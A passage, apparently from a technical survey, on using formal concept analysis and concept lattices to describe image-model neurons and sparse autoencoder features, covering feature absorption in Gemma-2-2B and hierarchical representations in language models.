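The other seven implications hold because some combination of labels, such as "leg" with "wheel", never occurs in the data. By definition, a combination that never occurs implies every label, so even "leg AND wheel → fish" is valid, though adding a table on castors to the data would refute it.

*Constructing a Knowledge Base for Gene Regulatory Dynamics by Formal Concept Analysis* (2008) describes attribute exploration, a procedure that uses such lists to collect the missing knowledge from people. The program shows an expert an implication that holds in the table. The expert either accepts it as true in general or supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. For example, the expert would accept that every dog is an animal, but could use image 7 to refute the claim that every picture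 of a dog shows a leg.

With a vocabulary like Broden's, an expert could face a huge number of questions about combinations that are impossible or just weren't photographed, unless the program is told in advance which labels exclude each other. The labels that Mu and Andreas used form about 610,000 pairs, and many of those pairs never occur together.

### OR and NOT need more than the lattice

Every node corresponds to an AND-rule, but the rules for neurons also use OR and NOT. The join of two nodes usually contains more images than their OR. "Dog" and "car" share no labels, so their join contains all the images, including the fish and the table. If a neuron fires on the two dogs and the car, "dog OR car" scores 1, while the best node in the lattice, "dog", scores 0.67.

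One remedy is to give "dog OR car" its own column, which adds one node to the example. *Mining Generalized Patterns from Large Databases using Ontologies* (2009) uses this kind of merging to replace specific attributes with general ones, as "vehicle" could replace "car" and "bicycle". In *On the Size of ∃-Generalized Concepts*, Kwuida, Kuitché and Temgoua (2017) constructed tables in which merging just two attributes with OR enlarges the lattice, even though it leaves fewer columns. In one table with 22 attributes, the number of nodes rises from 1,572,865 to 2,097,152. They also show that adding one column can at most double the number of nodes.

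NOT works similarly, with each label getting a second column that has crosses wherever the first has none. *Optimization in Engine Design via Formal Concept Analysis using Negative Attributes* (2016) applies this extension to engines. Adding these columns to the original six-image table raises the number of nodes from 12 to 64, one for each possible subset of the images. Even OR-rules then have equivalents that use only AND and NOT. For example, "NOT cat AND NOT fish AND NOT bicycle AND NOT table" picks out images 1 and 4, just as "dog OR car" does. The two rules can give different results on new data, since a photograph of a boat fits the first but not the second.

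If rules can use AND, OR and NOT freely, a simpler way to find which ones the data can separate is to group images that have exactly the same labels. No rule can separate two images in the same group, but for any two groups, some rule picks out one and not the other. A rule's mask is therefore a union of whole groups, and k groups allow 2ᵏ different masks. The seven images have seven different sets of labels, which makes 128 masks. Nine labels allow 2⁵¹² logically different rules, so 2⁵⁰⁵ rules share each mask. Limiting rules to three labels, for example, leaves fewer rules, but some still share a mask.

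This also gives a test for ties between full rules, since two rules have the same mask if and only if they agree on every combination of labels that occurs in the data. La Rosa and Gilpin's two ball-pit rules, for example, disagree only about ball pits in dining rooms, which never occur in their dataset. A program could list the combinations on which two tied rules disagree. To separate the rules, someone would have to find or generate a picture with one of those combinations, provided that the labelling scheme allows it.

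### Labelling errors and the size of the lattice

An implication fails after a single exception, even if the exception is a mistake. Suppose an annotator forgot the label "animal" on one of a dataset's twenty dog pictures. "Dog → animal" no longer holds, and "dog" and "dog AND animal" become separate nodes in the lattice. Association rules, the more tolerant version from data mining, would record that the implication holds for 95% of the dog pictures.

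Another approach is to keep the exact lattice but rank its nodes. Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016), in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*, compare many such rankings. One of them, stability, measures how much a node depends on particular objects:

stability(A, B) = (number of subsets C of A with C′ = B) / 2^|A|,

where |A| is the number of objects in the extent. This is the probability that the intent stays the same if each object in the extent has an even chance of being dropped. In the dog example, assume that the pictures have no labels other than "dog" and "animal". The node with the intent "dog" exists only because of the faulty picture, and it disappears whenever that picture does, so its stability is 0.5. The node with the intent "dog, animal" survives as long as one of the other nineteen pictures remains, so its stability is almost 1.

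But the calculation gives the same result if the label is "leg" instead of "animal" and the twentieth dog is lying in long grass. Stability can't distinguish a labelling error from a rare but genuine counterexample. A researcher who discards unstable nodes to remove noise may also discard the only picture that separates two rules. Kuznetsov and Makhalova similarly note that ranking nodes by the size of their extents can discard interesting rare ones.

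Errors can also make the lattice much larger. Ten images that all have the same ten labels form a single node. If annotators forget a different label on each image, the lattice has 1,024 nodes, although 90% of the crosses remain. A table of n objects and n attributes in which each object lacks exactly one attribute, different for each object, is called a contranominal scale, and its lattice has 2ⁿ nodes. *Some Notes on Polyadic Concept Analysis* (2022) reports a theorem by Albano and Chornomaz that a large lattice always has a large contranominal scale within its table.

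Adding columns for NOT gives the six-image table the same pattern. Each image has all of "NOT dog", "NOT cat", "NOT fish", "NOT car", "NOT bicycle" and "NOT table" except the one that contradicts its own label, so the lattice grows to 64 nodes.

Broden's layout helps limit the number of nodes in the lattice as long as the table has no negated columns. In the version that Mu and Andreas used, a pixel usually has at most four labels, one of each type. Four labels have only sixteen subsets, so each distinct combination of labels in the data can add at most sixteen nodes. This limit no longer holds with negated columns, because a pixel with four labels then also has about 1,100 negated ones.

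### Lattices of neurons

Neurons can also serve as the attributes, with a cross wherever a neuron responds to a picture. Each node is then a set of pictures together with all the neurons that respond to every one of them. The nodes have no labels until a person looks at the pictures and tries to name what they have in common.

*Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres and Földiák, 2008) applies this arrangement to a monkey's brain. In its introductory example, one imaginary neuron responds to a monkey's face and a human face, and another responds to a monkey's face and a monkey's hand. The first neuron's node contains faces, the second's contains parts of monkeys, and their meet contains the monkey's face. More specific concepts thus have more active neurons.

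Endres and Földiák used recordings from 26 cells in a region of the visual cortex that responds to faces. The stimuli were 1,704 pictures of people, monkeys, other animals, fruit, scenes and drawings, shown in rapid succession for 55 milliseconds each. They used a statistical procedure to convert each cell's response to yes or no, and excluded cells whose responses might have been random or whose timing was uncertain. Not every cell was tested with every picture, so they analysed two tables with no missing entries, one with 13 cells and 364 pictures and one with 12 cells and 600 pictures.

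One part of the first lattice contained only faces. Nodes near its top contained human and cartoon faces, to which three cells responded. Nodes further down mostly added single monkey faces, and the lowest had seven responding cells. Endres and Földiák suggest that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than it represents people. In the second lattice, some nodes contained faces and others roundish things, and a node below them contained pictures that were both. *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding* (Endres, Földiák and Priss, 2008) reports a similar arrangement of faces in a table with 16 cells and 310 pictures, where the more specific nodes also included the faces of the monkey's caregivers.

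To check the interpretation, Endres and Földiák randomly reassigned the pictures to the recorded responses. The lattice kept its shape, but an observer could no longer find names for the nodes. This supports the names given to the original nodes, which do group similar pictures, but it also shows that the shape alone is no evidence of meaning. The structures they described also remained under a stricter threshold, though some pictures moved up the lattice.

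They also generated random responses of ten imaginary neurons to ten stimuli, to see how the share of active neurons affects the lattice. When each stimulus activated a single neuron of its own, the lattice had only ten nodes between top and bottom. When each stimulus activated five neurons, the lattice had many more nodes, many of which were neither the most specific node for any stimulus nor the most general node for any neuron. Likewise, a low activation threshold for artificial neurons should give a more crowded lattice than the usual threshold of the top 0.5% of activations.

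In 2021, Kwuida and Ignatov still described it as an open question what formal concept analysis can do for deep learning. *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022, revised 2026) applies formal concept analysis to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. It uses two tables to describe a network, one with each neuron's activation for each image and one with the weight that connects each neuron to each output class.

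Before simplifying these numbers, they checked how much of the network's behaviour the tables capture. Each image and each class is a row of numbers, one per neuron, so they assigned every image to the class with the closest row. For 22 of 24 networks trained on ImageNet, this matched the network's own classification on at least 93% of 100,000 images. The lowest agreement was 57.5%, for MobileNetV1, a small network.

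Formal concept analysis needs yes-or-no entries instead of numbers, so Hirth and Hanika chose a threshold and gave each neuron two columns, one for values above it and one for values at or below it. Among the ImageNet networks they list with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, agreement fell to 55% for one, 4% for another and practically zero for two more. Without negative values, it is difficult to find a threshold that makes "not active" informative. For two networks with Swish, a function that allows some negative values, agreement was 76% and 96%. A neuron mask also reduces activations to yes or no, though with a different threshold, and these figures suggest how much information can be lost that way.

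Thresholds worked much better in networks that Hirth and Hanika trained on pictures of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables. These networks used tanh, whose values range from −1 to 1, so a threshold of zero splits the values about evenly. A network with only 16 neurons in its last hidden layer kept 94% agreement. For five other networks, a decision tree built on the yes-or-no table matched the network's answers in 88% to 99% of cases, while a tree built on the raw numbers matched them in fewer than 2%.

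In one of the five, a type of cherry and a type of plum had identical rows in the yes-or-no table, and in another, two kinds of apple did. Any rule over these thresholded neurons must therefore accept both fruits in a pair or neither, even though finer differences in activation may still separate them in the network.

The lattices were far too large to draw. With 16 neurons and their negated columns, they had between 126,487 and 134,100 nodes. Leaving out the negated columns reduced this to between 5,200 and 6,573. With 32 neurons, the full lattices had more than three million nodes. Hirth and Hanika note that a researcher can still compute implications without building the whole lattice, and can examine only the part that contains a few confusing fruits.

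To describe neurons in words, they added a table of each fruit's colours, shapes and biological family, and searched for combinations of these attributes associated with particular neurons. One rule states that fruits that are not brown, not stained, not orange and not star-shaped give neuron 13 a low value. Another states that low values for neurons 9, 13 and 14 together mean that the fruit is orange, with a confidence of about 54%. The two rules are compatible because the first does not exclude low values of neuron 13 for orange fruits. The quality of such rules depends on the added table, just as the rules for image neurons depend on the probing vocabulary.

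Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, build lattices from the neurons of sparse autoencoders. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) uses lattices as training targets.

### Logic rules from a three-dimensional table

Triadic concept analysis extends the method to tables with three dimensions. A triadic concept is a box of crosses that can't be extended in any direction without including an empty cell. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) uses these boxes to turn a small network into logical rules that include OR and NOT.

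The method depends on an unusual input. Instead of a few attributes, the network receives one number for every combination of attributes being present or absent. Each attribute has a value between 0 and 1, and the number for a combination is a product. If the first attribute is 0.8 and the second is 0.1, the four inputs are:

| Combination | Calculation | Input | Example weight | Rounded weight | In binary |
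|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 | −8 | 0 | 00 |
| second only | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| first only | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| both | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The network has one layer of ReLU neurons, each either on or off for a given input. Schmitt calls a set of inputs that switch on the same neurons a cell. Within a cell, the output is a weighted sum, which is 3.1 with the example weights. Schmitt rescales the weights, rounds them down to whole numbers and writes these in binary. The three dimensions of the table are the cells, the combinations and the binary digits, and a cross marks every digit that is 1.

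The largest box in this example covers both digits of "first only" and "second only" and gives the rule "exactly one of the two attributes", with a weight of 3. The remaining cross gives the rule "both attributes", with a weight of 2. The new score is 3 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.08 = 2.38, just above the rescaled cut-off of 2.36. A second input with values of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 2.1, which is below the cut-off, so both inputs keep the class the network gave them. OR and NOT cause no difficulty here because each combination already specifies which attributes are absent, and a set of combinations is an OR.

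Schmitt tested the method on data about 356 people, half of whom had donated blood. The four attributes were the times since the first and last donations, the number of donations and the total amount of blood donated. The network had 16 inputs and five ReLU neurons and was 74% accurate. The rules, based on weights with seven binary digits, were also 74% accurate. Four boxes were enough to cover the five most important cells, which contained 305 of the people. Each box was 70% to 72% accurate on the people it covered.

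One of these boxes gives a simple rule that selects people with a recent last donation, many donations, a large total and a short history. Everyone it selected was a donor, but it found only 9% of the donors. Two others produce logic trees with six and seven branches. Schmitt considers these trees hard to interpret and therefore examines them branch by branch.

The number of inputs doubles with every attribute. Four attributes need 16 inputs and twenty need more than a million, so the method can't handle a vocabulary like Broden's. It also requires a network trained on these combinations from the start, so it can't be used on existing image classifiers.

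## Nested concepts in language model features

Overlapping labels distort the comparison between an image neuron and a rule. In language models, nested concepts can also distort the unit that the rule is meant to describe. Researchers who study these models often explain sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons, and training can leave a general feature inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers.

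A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at each layer by a long list of activations, x. According to a common hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of these activations. The directions overlap slightly, which lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons but also makes single neurons respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions in two steps:

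- The encoder gives each feature an activation, aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
- The decoder adds up the active features' directions, x̂ = Σ aᵢdᵢ + c, to get a copy of x.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ. The first term makes x̂ an accurate copy of x. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with each activation, so that only a few features are active on each token. A Top-K autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k highest activations. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token.

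A feature's mask is the set of tokens on which the feature is active, so researchers can match the mask with labels and rules as they do for image neurons.

### Why a general feature stays silent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied nesting using the first letters of tokens. The correct labels are never in doubt, because spelling determines that "short" starts with s. They prompted models for a word's first letter and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read the letter from the activations. For each letter, they then looked for the feature whose direction best matched the probe's.

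Some letters had more than one feature. One autoencoder, for example, had separate features for lowercase l and uppercase L. This is feature splitting, in which a general feature of a small autoencoder becomes several specific features in a larger one. It does little harm to a description because each specific feature still has an accurate label.

Feature absorption is more misleading. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with s" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activations for "sand" are f₁ and those for "short" are f₁ + f₂. An autoencoder can copy both in two ways:

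| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction of the "starts with s" feature | f₁ | f₁ − f₂ |
| Decoder direction of the "short" feature | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
| Active features on "sand" | "starts with s" | "starts with s" |
| Active features on "short" | both | only "short" |
| Copying error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption saves one activation every time "short" occurs and costs nothing in accuracy. Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. If p₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, the two features contribute

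p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

to the sum that the penalty charges for. This falls steadily as δ rises. If the general concept occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, full absorption lowers the contribution from 0.30 to 0.25.

Chanin and colleagues used these frequencies in an experiment with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing whenever both were present.

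A faithful rule for the letter feature is therefore "starts with s AND NOT short". This exclusion is accurate because the feature does not activate on "short", whereas a rule for an image neuron can include "AND NOT cat" even if the neuron responds to cats. A reader could still wrongly conclude that the model does not represent "short" as starting with s, when its activations for "short" contain the "starts with s" direction as usual.

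Absorption can happen even when the nesting is imperfect. In another of their experiments, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation fell from 1.00 when the general concept was alone to 0.67 when both were present. Like the IoU, the sparsity penalty depends on which concepts occur together, not on why. An autoencoder could presumably absorb "kitchen" into "sink" if nearly all the sinks in its data were in kitchens.

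Such partial absorption also makes the mask depend on the threshold. When the strength of the general concept varied, its feature fired at 0.22 in one case where both concepts were present and not at all in another. A threshold of zero would include the first case in the mask, but a threshold that admits only the strongest activations would exclude both.

### "Short" and other missing words

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of nested concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. One feature appeared to detect tokens that start with s, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its direction matched the probe for words starting with s only about a fifth as well as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with s" direction.

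Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the part of the feature that pointed in the probe's direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore supplying the first-letter information.

To measure how common absorption is, the researchers looked for tokens whose letter the probe identified even though none of that letter's own features fired. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other feature pointed partly in the letter's direction and had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low because it leaves out tokens that several features absorb together.

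*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in a small model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature.

A search for the rule with the highest IoU would probably miss such exceptions. Suppose 5,050 tokens start with s and a feature fires on all but 50 of them. "Starts with s" has an IoU of 0.990, and excluding one of those 50 raises it by only 0.0002. The search could exclude a word only if the vocabulary had a label for it, and a three-label rule could exclude only two, because "starts with s" takes up one label. The reported rule would be "starts with s", which is nearly right but omits every exception.

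### Which concepts features can separate

Absorption explains why a feature might avoid a nested concept, but whether the feature can do so depends on where the concept lies among the activations. Zhang and colleagues give exact conditions for this using geometry. They treat a concept as a set of points and examine which features could separate it from all other data.

A feature with a ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary. Several features that must all fire together pick out a region with flat sides, which is always convex: if two points lie inside it, so does the straight line between them. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it. For a concept C and the remaining data D, Zhang and colleagues prove that:

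- one feature can separate C from D if and only if the convex hull of C does not meet the convex hull of D, including the boundary of that hull;
- some finite set of features joined by AND can separate them if and only if the convex hull of C does not meet D itself, including the boundary points of D.

Suppose cats, dogs and horses lie on a line at 1, 2 and 3. One feature can separate cats from the others with a boundary at 1.5. No single feature can separate dogs, because they lie between the other two, but a feature for "above 1.5" joined by AND with one for "below 2.5" can. No number of features joined by AND can separate "animals other than dogs", because any range that includes both cats and horses also includes dogs.

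This is why a child concept can be hard to separate from the rest of its parent. If dogs lie among the other animals, "dog" needs several boundaries, and "animal AND NOT dog" has no equivalent that uses only AND. In the "short" example, the separation is easy because the child has its own direction. "Sand" lies at f₁ and "short" at f₁ + f₂, so one flat boundary can divide them.

Boundary points matter less in practice. If a concept covers the interval from 0 to 1 and the other data continue from 1 to 2, exact separation fails only at 1, where they touch. A feature that stops there makes no measurable error.

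The theorems establish that suitable features could exist, but training may not produce them. On ten ImageNet classes, a linear classifier trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of about 0.998 on its own training images. The best combinations of features reached 0.897 for Top-K autoencoders and 0.752 for ReLU autoencoders. The labels gave the classifier an advantage, but its score shows that the activations contained the information needed to identify the classes in those images.

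Zhang and colleagues also tested the geometry on artificial clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405, while seven features joined by AND reached 0.887. A feature that is a poor detector by itself can therefore be a necessary part of a good description.

Adding features reduces the error slowly when there are many dimensions. For a smooth, rounded region in r dimensions, the theory bounds the error from using m features at a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many features in three dimensions and 32 times as many in eleven.

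Top-K features do not follow the same conditions, because a feature with a positive score is still inactive if k others score higher. Its mask can therefore be split into separate pieces. In effect, each Top-K feature has an unstated exclusion, "AND NOT where k other features are stronger". This can be useful, as 12 of 15 real image and text concepts had their best match in a single Top-K feature.

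### A hierarchy from labels that are not nested

Autoencoders can also produce a hierarchy when the labels have none. Zhang and colleagues made twelve partly overlapping clusters, arranged in an inner and an outer circle, and gave each its own label, so that no cluster was a subcategory of another.

For each cluster, they identified every feature that fired on all its training points, then found the region where all those features fire together. This region is the cluster's closure, with features in place of labels. The regions for inner clusters contained 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters contained only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. Outer clusters therefore often appeared to be subcategories of inner ones.

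This is probably because a feature's mask has only one boundary and extends indefinitely beyond it, so a feature that covers an inner cluster will often also cover whatever lies further out in the same direction. Two masks may therefore be nested because of how the clusters are arranged, not because their meanings are related.

Such a hierarchy also misleads anyone who names the features. Zhang and colleagues selected the best combination of features for each cluster, then gave that combination its best-fitting label. The label was wrong in at least 80% of cases when the cluster's region contained another whole cluster, but in fewer than 5% when the region lay inside another cluster's and contained no other cluster.

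### Letters and prefixes in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues used first letters again to test whether real nesting persists in a language model. They ran Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens made up of English letters and applied 36 autoencoders to its activations after layer 12. Half the autoencoders used ReLU and half used Top-K. Both types came in sizes of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, with six levels of sparsity for each size.

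The smallest feature that fired on at least 70% of a letter's tokens represented that letter, and the feature's mask served as the letter's node in a concept lattice. A letter had no usable node if no feature reached 70%, or if the smallest one that did fired on more than half of all tokens.

Only 5% of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter had a node that matched the letter. Most often (55%), the node contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was typically 2.7 times as large. The node for b, for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so the features seem to detect something like "this letter near the start".

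No simple rule described these nodes well, but the usual test did not show this. A language model proposed a rule for the b node that scored an F1 of 0.93 on a sample of held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so tokens outside the node were much rarer in it than in the vocabulary, and an overly broad rule made few mistakes on it.

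Zhang and colleagues then tested pairs of nested concepts. Most were spelling patterns, such as tokens that start with "st" within tokens that start with "s", and a few were word lists, such as weekdays within "time". As a control, they replaced the set of tokens for each two-letter prefix with a random set of the same size, drawn from all tokens that start with the same first letter.

| Relation between the two nodes | All 58,104 pairs | Two-letter prefix and its letter | Random subset and its letter |
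|---|---|---|---|
| Nested like the concepts | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| The same node | 39.4% | 38.2% | 64.1% |
| Neither contains the other | 29.3% | 26.8% | 1.4% |
| Nested the wrong way round | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| No node for the larger concept | 30.1% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

The 0.8% is striking but is weak evidence about meaning, because random subsets are hardly ever nested either. A concept shares its parent's node when no smaller feature covers 70% of it. The third row is better evidence, because real prefixes end up outside their letter's node about twenty times as often as random subsets do.

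Tokens with the prefix "tw", for example, start with t but also have w near the start. In one autoencoder, they fall within the node for w, which is smaller than the node for t and therefore becomes the node for "tw". Only 6% of the w node lies inside the t node. A person sorting by spelling would place "tw" under t alone, but among these features it has two parents, t and w.

Word lists showed a similar pattern, so the problem is not limited to spelling. About 60% of them had a node outside their group's node, compared with 13% of random subsets, although 12% stayed properly nested.

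### What the 70% definition assumes

These results depend on counting one set as part of another when at least 70% of the first lies inside the second. If a feature had to fire on every token of a concept, nesting would be mathematically guaranteed, but the lattice would be almost useless here because the larger concept would have no usable node in 96% of the pairs.

Nesting relations that tolerate exceptions can't be chained the way strict ones can (every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so every dog is an animal). Suppose concept A counts as nested in concept B when at least 70% of A's tokens are also in B. If A has 10 tokens, 7 of them in B, and B has 30 tokens, 21 of them in C, then A is nested in B and B is nested in C. But A's 7 tokens in B could all be among the 9 tokens of B that are outside C, and its other 3 could be outside C too, so A and C might not share any tokens.

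Combining features also risks losing part of a concept. Three features might fire on 100%, 80% and 80% of a concept's tokens, but all three might fire together on only 60%. When Zhang and colleagues combined all the features that covered a letter, as formal concept analysis normally would, the tokens on which all of them fired included less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 84% of cases for Top-K and 99% for ReLU. Using only the smallest feature avoids this, but it allows "tw" to move to w because w's feature happens to be smaller.

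Choosing the smallest feature does not explain the poor match for letters, since choosing the feature with the highest F1 also produced a match in only 5% of cases. The 70% threshold is harder to assess because Zhang and colleagues set it by hand and only partly checked other values.

### Starting from the features

The features form a hierarchy that makes sense to people, more so than the human hierarchy fits the features. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues found an upper feature, the smallest one that contains at least 70% of the original feature's tokens. For instance, features for Reuters and CNN both lie under a feature for news media.

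A language model wrote a rule for each feature in a pair, and the rules were applied to new tokens. The upper feature counted as a hypernym, a more general category, if its rule matched the lower feature's tokens and the lower feature's rule did not match the upper feature's other tokens.

| Share of all tokens on which the upper feature fires | Pairs tested | Upper feature was a hypernym |
|---|---|---|
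| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

No pair passed when an unrelated feature of similar size replaced the upper one, so the 70% pass rate is well above chance. But with only 40 pairs, the true rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. It also applies to only a minority of features, because 87% of the features that lie under another are under one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Most of the nesting in the lattice therefore doesn't reflect a relation between categories.

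Combining features with AND was also far more informative than combining them with AND NOT. For 120 pairs of features that often fire together, a short rule described the tokens on which both fire with an F1 above 0.7 in 31% of cases. Such a rule existed for the tokens on which one fires and the other does not in 1–4% of cases. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs of sorting and arranging overlapped on verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". The tokens on which only one feature of a pair fired were usually a miscellaneous set of peripheral cases.

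### Is an absorbing feature really a subcategory?

Zhang and colleagues challenge the usual account of absorption, in which a child feature takes over some of its parent's cases, as "short" does with "starts with s". They identified 7,067 absorbing features, which carried a letter's direction on at least three tokens where the letter's own features were inactive. None lay inside the letter's main feature, and 99.99% were incomparable with it, meaning that neither contained the other.

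This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because absorption itself makes masks incomparable. If the "short" feature has completely absorbed the letter's direction, the letter's feature never fires where "short" does. The usual account therefore predicts that the two masks won't overlap at all, even though every "short" token starts with s.

A better reason to doubt the account is that about half of the absorbing features' tokens did not start with the letter. In one autoencoder, the main feature for s missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and one other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to the sequence "st", and only 56% of its tokens start with s. The rest include "estanding" and "RestController", so "starts with s" and "contains st" are overlapping concepts, and neither is a kind of the other.

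Many other absorbing features respond to a word together with its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". Two of these start with l and two with a. The proof by Chanin and colleagues does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. If a feature for "love" also added the direction for l, absorption would still reduce the number of activations, but it would introduce an error on "amor".

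The two accounts can both be right about different features. "Short" is fully nested within "starts with s", and the toy experiments show that nesting is enough to cause absorption. The Gemma-2-2B results suggest that, in practice, absorption is more common between concepts that overlap without being nested.

Absorption is also spread across many features. In one large, sparse autoencoder, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing features, and the 26 most important accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. A complete rule for the letter's feature would therefore need dozens of exclusions. Some tokens that fail to activate the letter's feature would need a different explanation, because no other feature absorbs them. For example, many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber" fail to activate the feature for b, apparently because the model represents their first letter weakly.

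A rule can accurately exclude a word without that word suppressing the feature. In the sparsest Top-K autoencoders, the letter's feature had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where only a more specific feature fired. It did not fire on those tokens because at least k other features scored higher.

The number of features allowed to fire therefore changes the description of the same letter. These are the averages for Top-K autoencoders with about 65,000 features:

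| Active features per token | Letter's tokens on which only a more specific feature fires | Chance that the letter's feature fires when a more specific one does | Letters on which the feature fires at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 4% | 91% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 99% | 8.9 |

An accurate rule is a letter with a long list of exclusions when 40 features are active, and closer to nine letters joined by OR when 640 are active. The middle setting comes closest to the human hierarchy, but even there only 42% of the tokens that activate the feature start with its letter. Adjusting the sparsity can replace absorption with excessive breadth, but it did not produce a clean feature for each letter in these autoencoders.

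### Evidence that models do encode hierarchies

A model may still contain the hierarchy even when the set of features is distorted. In the toy experiments, the data contained a perfect hierarchy, and absorption arose entirely in the autoencoder.

Several researchers look for hierarchy directly in a model's representations. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent categories as flat-sided regions and find that hierarchical relations correspond to directions at right angles. Their method handles only single-token concepts, so it can't test whether "Babe Ruth" falls under "baseball player". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to longer names by learning a linear map from a concept's representation at one layer to its parent's representation at a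 later layer.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) connects directions with concept lattices by giving each attribute, such as "can fly" or "has fur", a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if it lies beyond the threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Xiong proves that this produces a concept lattice, but the proof would work even for random directions, because every yes-or-no table of objects and attributes has a lattice. Experiments are therefore needed to show that the lattice is meaningful.

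Xiong took five groups of concepts from WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition) and had GPT-4o list attributes for each group and label which concepts have them. Directions estimated from these labels recovered the attributes with F1 scores of 70–83% in three models, compared with 45–50% for random directions.

To predict whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong scored how strongly A has the attributes that are prominent in B:

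Inclusion(A, B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)).

Here π_A(m) measures how far A points in the direction of attribute m, σ turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and φ gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. "Dog" should score highly under "animal" because dogs have the attributes typical of animals, while "animal" should score lower under "dog".

The predictions had F1 scores of 57–77% when compared with WordNet. A simpler method based on averages scored 51–67% and did better in only one of the fifteen comparisons, plants in Mistral-7B. This is reasonable evidence that the representations contain information about subsumption, though far from a complete taxonomy.

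The method's intersections are less convincing. The highest-ranked terms for "horse AND zebra" include "pony" and "stallion", and those for "dog AND wolf" include "puppy" and "beagle", but no pony is a zebra and no beagle is a wolf. The operation seems to find things that resemble both concepts rather than things that belong to both.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, also find mixed results for six relations between words. Words in asymmetric relations to a target, such as its categories or parts, occupy a fairly distinct region, but the representations reflect the logical properties of those relations only moderately well. They also describe two earlier studies with limited results. A 2020 study of BERT, an older language model, identified category pairs with over 90% accuracy when the more specific word had appeared in the probe's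 training, but under 60% when both words were new. A 2025 study of part-whole relations found a common direction only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

These results are compatible with the failures in Gemma-2-2B. Xiong estimated directions from GPT-4o's labels for chosen attributes, so this method can find a hierarchy even if it is only one of many structures in the activations. An autoencoder receives no labels, and its training favours features that reconstruct the activations with the lowest loss. A model can therefore hold information about a category even if no single feature's mask matches that category.

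### Training features at several levels

Bussmann and colleagues try to preserve general features by changing how the autoencoder is trained. Their Matryoshka autoencoder puts its features in a fixed order and groups them into nested dictionaries. The first dictionary might contain the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and the last all of them. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activations using only its own features, and training minimizes the sum of these errors.

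Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with s" but has no room for "short". On the word "short", whose activations are f₁ + f₂, it can't reconstruct f₂, which leaves a squared error of 1. If absorption also stops "starts with s" from firing on this word, the smallest dictionary's error rises to 2, although a larger dictionary would still save an activation.

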